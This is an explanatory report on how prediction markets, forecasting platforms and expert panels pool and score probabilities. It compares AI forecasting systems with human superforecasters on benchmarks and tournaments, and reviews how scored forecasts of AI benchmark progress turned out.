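# Institutional adoption of prediction markets and aggregated forecasts for AI risk

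## How forecasts are pooled, scored and put to use

An aggregated forecast is a single probability or estimate computed from many people's forecasts. One way to produce it is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Forecasting platforms collect probabilities directly, tournaments add prizes for accuracy, and expert panels put the same questions to chosen specialists.

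Researchers first tested these methods mostly on elections, sport and company sales. Forecasters now also use them to predict how capable AI systems will become and whether those systems will do serious harm. AI developers and governments have to act on both questions before the answers are known, and aggregated forecasts are one possible guide. Their usefulness depends on their accuracy and on whether anyone in the institution would act differently because of them.

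### Prices as probabilities

A prediction market contract might pay $1 if a named candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. If the chance of a win is p, the contract is worth $1 × p + $0 × (1 − p) on average, which is p dollars. In an efficient market, where prices already reflect what traders know, the price equals this expected value. A price of $0.54, the example in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), would therefore mean a 54% chance of a win. A trader who thinks the chance is 65% expects to gain 11 cents on each contract she buys at that price, and her buying pushes the price up, while a trader who thinks the chance is 40% sells.

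The price may not equal the traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski made this point in 2004 with a model of traders who are indifferent to risk and stake everything they own whenever the price differs from their belief. At a price of $0.33, a buyer can afford twice as many contracts as a seller with the same wealth, so supply meets demand only if sellers outnumber buyers two to one. This means a third of the traders believe the probability is above 33%, but the average belief across all traders could be well away from that figure.

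Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, modelled risk-averse traders. Under one standard assumption about risk (logarithmic utility, where an extra dollar matters less the richer one is), the price exactly equals the traders' mean belief, weighted by wealth. Under other plausible assumptions, the price differed from the mean, typically by less than one percentage point when beliefs spanned ten points. The gap was very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents, but it widened near $0 and $1 and as traders disagreed more. Questions about AI catastrophe tend to combine low probabilities with wide disagreement, the conditions under which the price approximates the mean belief least well.

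### A market maker for thin markets

Many exchanges run an order book, in which traders post offers to one another. This works when there are plenty of traders, but an internal market, open only to one organisation's staff, may have just a few dozen, and someone who wants to bet may find nobody to take the other side. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proposed an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell and is funded by a sponsor who wants the information. Order books and automated market makers are now both in use, and *Who Aggregates Information* (2026) analyses them side by side.

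The program counts the Yes shares (y) and No shares (n) that traders hold and computes

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where b is a number the sponsor picks at the start. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of a Yes share at any moment, in the notation that Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, give for any number of outcomes, is e^(y/b) divided by the sum of e^(y/b) and e^(n/b).

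Suppose b is 100 and nobody has bought anything. C is then 100 ln 2, or about $69.30, and the price is 50 cents. A trader who buys 50 Yes shares raises C to about $97.40, so she pays the difference of about $28.10, an average of 56 cents a share, and the price rises to 62 cents. She collects $50 if the event happens, for a profit of $21.90, and loses the $28.10 if it doesn't.

The most the sponsor can lose is b ln 2, about $69. This happens when traders become certain of the right answer and buy until the price is close to $1, because they have then paid b ln 2 less than the face value of their shares. With ten possible outcomes, the maximum loss is b ln 10, about $230. A larger b provides more liquidity, meaning that people can trade more without moving the price far. At b = 1,000, the same 50 shares cost about $25.30 and move the price only to 51%, but the sponsor could lose up to $693.

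Hanson derived the formula from scoring rules, which reward a single forecaster according to the probability she gave to what happened. In his design, anyone may replace the current forecast if she pays off the previous forecaster under the same rule. The trader above replaced 50% with 62%, and her gain or loss depends only on those two numbers and the outcome. The sponsor's total cost depends on the opening and closing prices, however many people traded in between.

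### Platforms, tournaments and panels

Metaculus, a forecasting platform with thousands of users, involves no trading. Users enter probabilities, and the site publishes their median, giving recent forecasts more weight. Its staff resolve each question by deciding how it turned out under criteria fixed in advance, so the wording matters a lot. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050 as an example of something readers could look up. If the facts remain too unclear, administrators resolve the question as "Ambiguous" and score nobody.

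The site also takes conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. They come in pairs, such as the chance of rain tomorrow if it rains today and the chance if it does not. The site cancels the forecast whose condition is not met, without scoring it.

A tournament adds a set of questions on one theme and a prize pool, often with a nonprofit or government agency as partner. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform sums how far each forecaster beat or trailed the others across the questions, squares the positive totals and pays in proportion to the squares, so twice the total earns four times the prize. Forecasters' records also help to identify superforecasters, people selected for accurate forecasts across many resolved questions. Yagudin and colleagues describe a selection process that required forecasts on at least 100 questions on a public site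 and then a three-month trial.

Organisers of expert panels invite people for their knowledge of a subject, ask them all the same questions, and commonly report the median answer. A panellist may know a great deal about AI but have no forecasting record. Markets are the only one of these methods in which trading itself produces the pooled number, though they are not always the most accurate.

### Choosing a formula

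Outside prediction markets, someone has to choose how to combine the forecasts. Suppose three forecasters give an event a 1%, 5% and 40% chance. The mean is 15.3% and the median is 5%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds here are 1 to 99, 1 to 19 and 2 to 3. Multiplying them, taking the cube root and converting the result back to a probability gives 6.6%.

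| Three forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 5%, 6% | 5.0% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 1%, 5%, 40% | 15.3% | 5% | 6.6% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 40% | 15.0% | 5% | 3.2% |
| 1%, 5%, 80% | 28.7% | 5% | 11.4% |

The formula used to pool forecasts hardly matters when forecasters roughly agree, but it can matter more than any one person's opinion when they disagree. The highest forecast largely determines the mean, which barely changes if the most sceptical forecaster says one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred. The same change can halve the geometric mean of odds. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are.

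The right pooling formula depends on why forecasters disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions under which several rules are correct. Averaging probabilities is correct if one of several alternative models applies and nobody knows which. If forecasters start from the same prior probability and each adds independent evidence, the pooled forecast should combine all of that evidence, and it can fall outside the range of the individual forecasts. In an example from the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence and both arrive at 25%, and their combined evidence justifies 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%.

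The same essay argues that the geometric mean of odds is never correct, because the pooled probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes may not add up to 1. For example, if three experts each give a different one of three outcomes 50% and the other two 25% each, the pooled probability of each outcome is about 32.5%, and the total is only about 97%. Tammet and colleagues find conditions under which the method is exact for a yes/no question, such as when the forecasters are all repeating the same evidence. Commenters on the essay replied that medians and averaged log-odds had scored better than plain means on single yes/no questions at Metaculus. That is a reason to prefer them for such questions, but with three outcomes the pooled probabilities may still not add up to 1.

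Some pooling formulas also push the result away from 50%, a correction called extremizing. It improved tournament scores in the earlier studies that Tammet and colleagues cite. The reasoning is that people who each have only part of the evidence make forecasts that are too cautious. If they all have the same part, the correction pushes the result too far.

### Scores and calibration

The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25.

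Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so events given 20% should happen about one time in five. Calibration is only part of accuracy. For example, Ann and Ben forecast the same ten questions, five of which turn out Yes. Ann says 50% for all ten. Ben says 80% for five, of which four happen, and 20% for the other five, of which one happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben has a better Brier score (0.16 against Ann's 0.25, where lower is better) because he distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

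The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Some plausible rules lack this property, such as a naive one described by Metaculus that awards the probability given to the actual outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster asked whether a fair die will land on six averages 0.80 points by answering 5%, but only 0.72 by giving the honest answer of 17%. Metaculus itself uses the logarithm of that probability, which is also a proper rule but penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. Going from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 points if she is right and loses her 2.3 if she is wrong.

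Pooling is appealing partly because the Brier score uses squared errors. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that, because squared error is convex, an averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual Brier scores. If the event does not happen, the forecasts of 1%, 5% and 40% have an average score of 0.054, while their mean forecast scores 0.024. The person who said 1% still does much better than the pool, but pooling protects a reader who cannot tell in advance which forecaster to trust.

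Market prices can be tested the same way, and the results are mixed. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million sports trades on Kalshi, a large American exchange for event contracts. Prices matched outcome frequencies well in the middle of a contract's life but diverged sharply from them near expiry. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compared markets across subjects and found a different pattern. Sports prices were fairly reliable within a week of the event, but more than a month ahead they were too close to 50%. At that range, a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of roughly 81% (if the correction is symmetrical around 50%). Political prices were often too close to 50% as well.

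Favourite–longshot bias is the overpricing of unlikely outcomes and underpricing of likely ones. A market can have this bias and still score well on average, which is why *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) treats accuracy and calibration as separate questions. A 3% price on a disaster deserves more suspicion than a 50% price on an election, even on an exchange with an excellent overall record.

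### Capability questions and risk questions

All these checks require known outcomes. A capability question might be whether any model will reach a given score on a named test by the end of next year. When that date arrives, someone looks up the score and grades every forecaster. After enough such questions, forecasters have a track record to examine, and Metaculus has published an analysis of how its AI forecasts performed.

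A risk question asks whether AI will cause a given harm. Some risk questions have near dates and modest thresholds, and forecasters can score these as usual. For example, a question might ask whether a cyberattack carried out by AI will cause a stated amount of damage within a year. The questions that matter most to policy concern rare or unprecedented events decades away, and bets on some of them can never pay out.

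Evidence of forecasters' accuracy accumulates slowly even when risk questions resolve every year. If twenty independent events each have a 5% chance, there is a 36% chance that none of them happens, and at 1% each that chance is 82%. If none of the twenty happens, that does little to distinguish a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 5%, although the second estimates five times the risk. The evidence on accuracy consists largely of scores for capability questions, but for catastrophic risk it is mostly indirect: how forecasters did on other questions, how far different groups agree, and how well they defend their reasoning. Skill at predicting test results may carry over to predicting harm, but a high score for predicting test results doesn't measure how well someone predicts harm.

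### Four degrees of adoption

Institutions can use a forecast in ways that commit them to very different things. The least binding use is to read or cite it. Journalists and policymakers increasingly cite market prices, according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, but citing a price does not oblige anyone to act on it.

An institution can also pay for forecasts. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2016) compares two markets funded by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. DAGGRE, on foreign events, had about 300 users a month, and Hanson expected SciCast, on science and technology, to draw about 3,000.

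A procedure can require a forecast without making the decision depend on it. For example, a developer's rules might require a written estimate of the probability of serious misuse before each model release, but allow managers to release the model regardless of the estimate.

At the fourth degree, the forecast can change a decision through a rule fixed in advance. The purest version is futarchy, Hanson's proposal for government by such rules. It relies on a decision market, which is a set of conditional markets, one for each option. Traders estimate a measure of welfare under each policy, and the policy with the highest estimate takes effect. Yagudin and colleagues, who describe the scheme, value information by the difference it makes to decisions, so even a very accurate forecast has almost no value to an institution that would have made the same decision without it.

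Under a binding rule, the technical choices above can also determine what an institution does. Suppose a company promises to delay a release if its panel puts the chance of serious harm above 10%, and the three panelists answer 1%, 5% and 40%. The company must wait if the rule uses the mean, which is about 15%, but can go ahead if it uses the median, which is 5%.

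## Experiments and benchmarks that compare markets, polls, teams and AI forecasters

A fair test of forecasting methods needs comparable people forecasting the same events at the same time. IARPA, the intelligence research agency, paid for the largest such test, a tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether a head of state would leave office by a given date. Most questions resolved within a year.

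The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, easily won IARPA's forecasting tournament. IARPA compared the teams with the pooled forecast of a control group. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the project beat that group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. Experiments on the project's thousands of volunteers help to explain the margin.

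### Training, teams and selection

Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to receive no training, learn to reason about probabilities or learn to think in scenarios. Within each group, they randomly assigned people to forecast alone, forecast alone but see what the crowd thought, or discuss the questions in online teams. Random assignment ruled out the possibility that teams did better only because keener people had chosen to join them.

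Probability training and teamwork both improved forecasting accuracy. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from a base rate (how often similar events have happened before) and to average several estimates if they had them. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, followed its effects over all four years and found that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Teamwork seems to have improved accuracy more, since Tetlock and Gardner report that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals after the first year.

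The project then moved the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck can't explain much of this, because about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next. But superforecasters weren't chosen at random, so the experiment can't separate the effects of their own talent, working with talented teammates, and knowing they had been selected.

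### Markets against pooled polls

The project also tested whether people forecast better by trading. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a prediction market or to a poll in which they stated probabilities, alone or in teams. Participants forecast 261 events over two seasons. The traders used an order book and competed on earnings, while the poll forecasters competed on Brier scores.

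Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls in both seasons. The researchers then discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the pooled result. With these corrections, the team polls beat the market, and polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions.

A market does some of this weighting automatically. The price moves with the latest trades, so stale opinions drop out, and traders who have been right have more money to bet with. This weighting probably accounts for much of the market's advantage over a plain average, and a formula can imitate it. But the formula needs a record of resolved questions to compute its weights, which people who forecast only rare catastrophes will not have. The experiment is also weak evidence of how a busy exchange with real money would have done.

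Traders and poll forecasters in that experiment were different people. In *Are Markets More Accurate than Polls?*, Dana and colleagues (2019) had the same people do both. Before each trade, participants had to state how likely they thought the event was, from 0 to 100. The researchers pooled these stated beliefs using formulas that had worked in earlier studies, and the pooled forecast was at least as accurate as the market price. Combining the pooled forecast with the price was significantly more accurate than using the price alone, so the traders apparently had information that the price did not reflect.

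This is good evidence that an organisation already running a market should ask its traders what they think, but weaker evidence that a poll could replace the market, because the people polled were active traders who could learn from the price.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov et al., 2024) suggests that who forecasts matters more than whether they use a market or a poll. Small groups of elite forecasters were more accurate than larger groups of ordinary ones, while markets and team polls were statistically tied. Among market designs, Hanson's automated market maker was more accurate than an order book, especially on questions with little trading, which are common in internal markets.

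### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that makes it research a question before answering. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one built by FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system divided the work among several runs of the model. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, but nobody will know before 2040 whether any of these forecasts was close.

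*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which ten agents research each question separately. Each agent searches, reads the results, decides what to look up next, and eventually gives a probability. A supervisor agent then reads the reasoning of all ten, identifies where they disagree, and runs more searches to settle those points. If the supervisor has high confidence in its revised forecast, the system uses that forecast. Otherwise, it uses the mean of the ten agents' probabilities.

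The last step extremizes the forecast, meaning it moves the forecast further from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. The system multiplies the log odds by √3, which turns a forecast of 70% into about 81%.

Alur and colleagues measured what each step contributed on about 500 questions. A single run had a Brier score of about 0.118, where lower is better. Averaging ten runs reduced it to 0.114, adding the supervisor reduced it to 0.1125, and the final correction reduced it to 0.108. A simpler supervisor, which read the ten forecasts and wrote a new one without doing any research, scored 0.117, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

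Search matters even more on live questions. The researchers ran the system on markets that were still open, 64 of which soon closed. On those 64, it scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without it, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

These systems are also cheap. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times.

### Three contests between AI systems and people

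The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which software generates from statistical series such as share prices. The other half are market questions from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The benchmark converts Brier scores into an index on which perfect forecasts score 100% and uninformed guesses score 50%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results.

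In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. The top-ranked system, Cassi's, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for the other systems ranged from 0.14 to 0.16. These results don't prove equality, and the institute says they fit parity better than AI superiority.

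Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In preliminary results, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest on about fifty questions, open to both people and AI systems. In spring 2026, people came first and second and Preseen's system came third. In the summer cup, which ended on 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat those of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

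Luck can have a large effect on results from only fifty questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, in the newsletter Telling the Future, compares recent tournament placings to "exhibition results", although its author works with Preseen and thinks AI systems are now close to human performance.

The best-controlled comparison is FutureEval, a series of Metaculus tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answer the same questions. Metaculus picks the professionals by their records on the site and the bots by their scores on a separate set of questions, so a bot can't qualify by being lucky on the questions used in the comparison. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots and, for yes/no questions, uses each team's median forecast.

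For a question that resolves Yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability to the professionals' probability. A negative score means the professionals did better. Over 99 questions in spring 2026, the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The bot team would get about that average score on a question if it forecast 79%, the professionals forecast 80%, and the event happened. A year earlier the bots had averaged −20, which corresponds to forecasting about 65% instead of 80%.

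*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals still led in the summer tournament, but by only 0.26 points, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

| Contest | Human side | AI side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Median of superforecasters' forecasts from July 2024 | Individual systems | No significant difference |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Anyone who entered | Individual systems | AI systems first, second and fifth |
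| FutureEval, spring 2026 | Ten professionals, pooled | Ten best bots, pooled | Professionals ahead by 1.25 points, not significant |
| FutureEval, summer 2026 | Ten professionals, pooled | Ten best bots, pooled | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points, not significant |

### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than the headlines suggest. ForecastBench and FutureEval both found gaps too small to distinguish from chance, and a single cup's ranking isn't enough to establish which side is better. However, the contests differ in ways that favour one side or the other.

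ForecastBench's superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024. AI systems have been answering newer questions since then, so the benchmark statistically adjusts for question difficulty to compare the two groups. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in the matter, but the IARPA experiments support its point about teamwork. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

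FutureEval has no such time gap, and its professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts. They also had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. The bots' near-tie with them is therefore more impressive than the near-tie on ForecastBench. Good Judgment replies, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's own superforecasters, whose method depends on teams. No published contest has yet compared the best AI systems with superforecasters working in their usual way.

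How AI systems compare with human forecasters also depends on the type of question. Dataset questions mostly require looking up a data series and calculating how often it moves by a given amount, which suits AI systems. They matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, before they did so on market questions. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions but trailed by 2.51 on yes/no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. Only nine questions were multiple-choice, so the 5.02-point gap could easily be noise.

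Forecasters can answer some market questions by relying on statistics more than judgement. Good Judgment points to one on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can approach through climate data. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on how many of its questions have a useful statistical history.

All these contests measure accuracy over fairly short periods. FutureEval's spring questions resolved within about five months, and the cup covers four months. The cup also rewards entrants for staying close to the truth for as long as possible, which probably helps programs that can recheck every question whenever the news changes.

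Pooling explains why the bot team almost matched the professional team in the spring tournament, even though nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and combining it with other good bots closed most of the gap. As in the IARPA tournament, choosing the right forecasters mattered more than having many of them, and adding weak bots lowered the team's score. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for a team of the top ten.

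### Do AI forecasters add anything to the price?

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, so an entrant can get a respectable score by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. An institution would gain nothing from a system that only repeats prices, because it could look them up for free and the system would be no help on questions without a market.

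*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, tested the extent of the problem. On market questions, ForecastBench calculates an adjusted score by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. A forecaster who submits the market price on the day forecasts are due gets zero. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026, against 0.100 for the market, which gave them an adjusted score of −0.017. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.022.

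Of the 527 entrants with enough resolved questions to test, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, because a few of 527 entrants will look better than the market by luck. Tested on their own, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly more accurate than the market.

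Dominus argues that testing the superforecasters and Cassi's system on their own is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it was already leading on much of the same data.

The count of 442 also makes the entrants look somewhat worse than they were, because it compares them with the price on the day forecasts were due, when ForecastBench had given them only an older, less accurate price. Even against that older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than a forecaster who copied it.

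ForecastBench tests this more directly by running simple models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. The models scored 68.1 on the index with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than the 50 earned by always answering 50%. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so these models lost accuracy when they departed from it.

Superforecasters also had the market price, and some of their written explanations refer to it. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it, because good forecasters with the same evidence should reach similar answers.

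The criticism that AI forecasters copy market prices is much less damaging to systems that do serious research. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 76 of ForecastBench's market questions while blocking its access to the main prediction markets, then repeated the test with the market price supplied.

| Forecasting method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.116 |
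| Language model with price | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 |
| Language model with search and price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model was less accurate than the market price, even when given that price. With search, it was more accurate than the price without being given it, and adding the price improved its forecasts further. But the sample is small, and the researchers ran the test after the events, so some articles may have revealed the outcomes. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results did. Under pessimistic assumptions about these leaks, the system's Brier score on the wider benchmark rose by less than 1%.

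The system did less well against markets with plenty of trading. On 1,610 questions from 322 such markets, it scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the price, scored 0.106. The AI forecasts were worse than the price but contained information that the price lacked, much as the traders' stated beliefs did in the study by Dana and colleagues. In the live test on 64 markets, with prices blocked, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but the sample was too small to show which was more accurate.

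Trading profits also suggest that some systems use information not reflected in the market price, since copying a price earns nothing. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, and FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio there had gained 6% since June. These cases became known because they succeeded, and nobody has published a count of the AI traders who lost money. Alexander attributes such gains partly to speed, because a program can search hundreds of small markets for errors that a person would need hours to find.

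AI forecasters have shown no such advantage on central bank decisions, where markets are large and closely watched. According to Good Judgment's summary, the Financial Times tested one on past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve and found it about as accurate as the market. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but it sells their forecasts, so the same claim from an independent source would carry more weight.

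### Conditional forecasts

Choosing between two policies calls for conditional forecasts, but there are no reported results for these from the contests above. AI systems should be useful here because they can answer any number of "if" questions, with no bets to refund when a condition is not met. Several companies already sell conditional forecasting as a feature.

The limited evidence on how well AI systems forecast conditional questions is discouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. The post gives no figures, but it describes the problem as something like the models not fully understanding what a condition was. Researchers at the institute thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions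 but expected gradual improvement. They were preparing a benchmark to measure performance on these questions.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose the economy tends to be weak in years after the opposition wins an election. The economy may already have been weak and helped the opposition win, in which case the victory did not cause the weakness. One way to address this is to forecast outcomes under many combinations of background conditions and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes/no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but an AI system could forecast them all with more computing. At least one company tries something like this, but no study shows how well it works.

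Researchers cannot check such answers in the real world, because each election happens only once. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change a single decision and play on. They can then compare an AI system's forecast of the change's effect with the actual effect. The approach assumes that a system's relative skill at ordinary, conditional and causal questions is similar inside and outside the game.

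### How far the results extend to AI questions

FutureEval's spring questions included the price of petrol in April, Tesla's first-quarter deliveries and the rank of March's global temperature. Forecasters can start from years of past values for each of these. A question about whether an AI model will pass a given test by December has the same form and will resolve as quickly, so skill on general questions should help with it. How much it has helped depends on whether past AI progress provides a usable base rate, and the evidence from scored forecasts on AI capabilities is mixed.

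Questions about AI catastrophe, which has no precedent and may be decades away, are much less like the questions in these contests. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over AI on questions that take years to resolve, but capable AI systems have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. The IARPA tournament didn't test people over years either, because its long questions lasted months.

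The findings about method probably generalize better than the scores. Training, discussion and careful pooling should help on most subjects, and an institution can adopt all three without running a market. Selecting and weighting forecasters by accuracy is harder to transfer. An AI risk panel could choose people with good records on short-run questions, as long as it accepts that those questions are easier.

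An institution considering an AI forecaster for AI risk should first check how it performs without a market price, because many risk questions have no active market. On ForecastBench, the simple models were close to guessing when they weren't given the price. Systems with good search did much better, but on events that journalists were already covering.

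## Forecasts of AI capabilities that have been scored

Forecasters of AI progress have less historical data to use than forecasters of petrol prices, and a single new model can suddenly change the best score on a test. Few pooled forecasts of AI capabilities have reached their resolution dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this shortage among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Most of the forecasts that have resolved concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare models.

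### Benchmark scores that arrived early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to forecast AI performance on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The pooled forecast was 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, close to the level forecast for three years later.

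The forecasters were also too low on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from secondary-school to professional level. They expected 57.1%, and the best model reached 67.5%. As with the previous benchmark, the result fell outside the range to which they had given a 90% chance. They did better on two vision benchmarks. They forecast 73.0% for video recognition, and the result was 75.3%. They forecast 70.4% for recognising images altered to fool the model, and the result was 66.6%.

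Weak incentives might explain some of this, since the prize money came to about $20 per person per question. So might the site's limit on how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with good records, to predict the MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be higher than the score actually reached in 2022.

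The jump came from one model, Google's Minerva, which raised the MATH record from 7% to 50%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting* (2023). Google published the result on the day of the contest's deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

Some forecasters did much better the following year. Steinhardt registered his own predictions in July 2022, and by June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. Metaculus users did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters had another month and could read Steinhardt's published predictions, but their forecast for MMLU was again far too low. Two questions aren't enough to show that Metaculus is the better platform.

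A participant in the Hypermind contest wrote in a comment that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months. Pooled forecasts can't include information that the best-informed people have promised to keep secret.

### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and they went through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Many questions concerned the long-run survival of humanity, but 38 of the 172 had resolved by mid-2025.

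The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the olympiad is the annual international mathematics contest for school pupils.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
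| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For a test score, the figure is presumably the probability that forecasters gave to a result at least as high as the actual one. Calibrated forecasters would average 50%, because results would fall above their median forecast as often as below it. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more.

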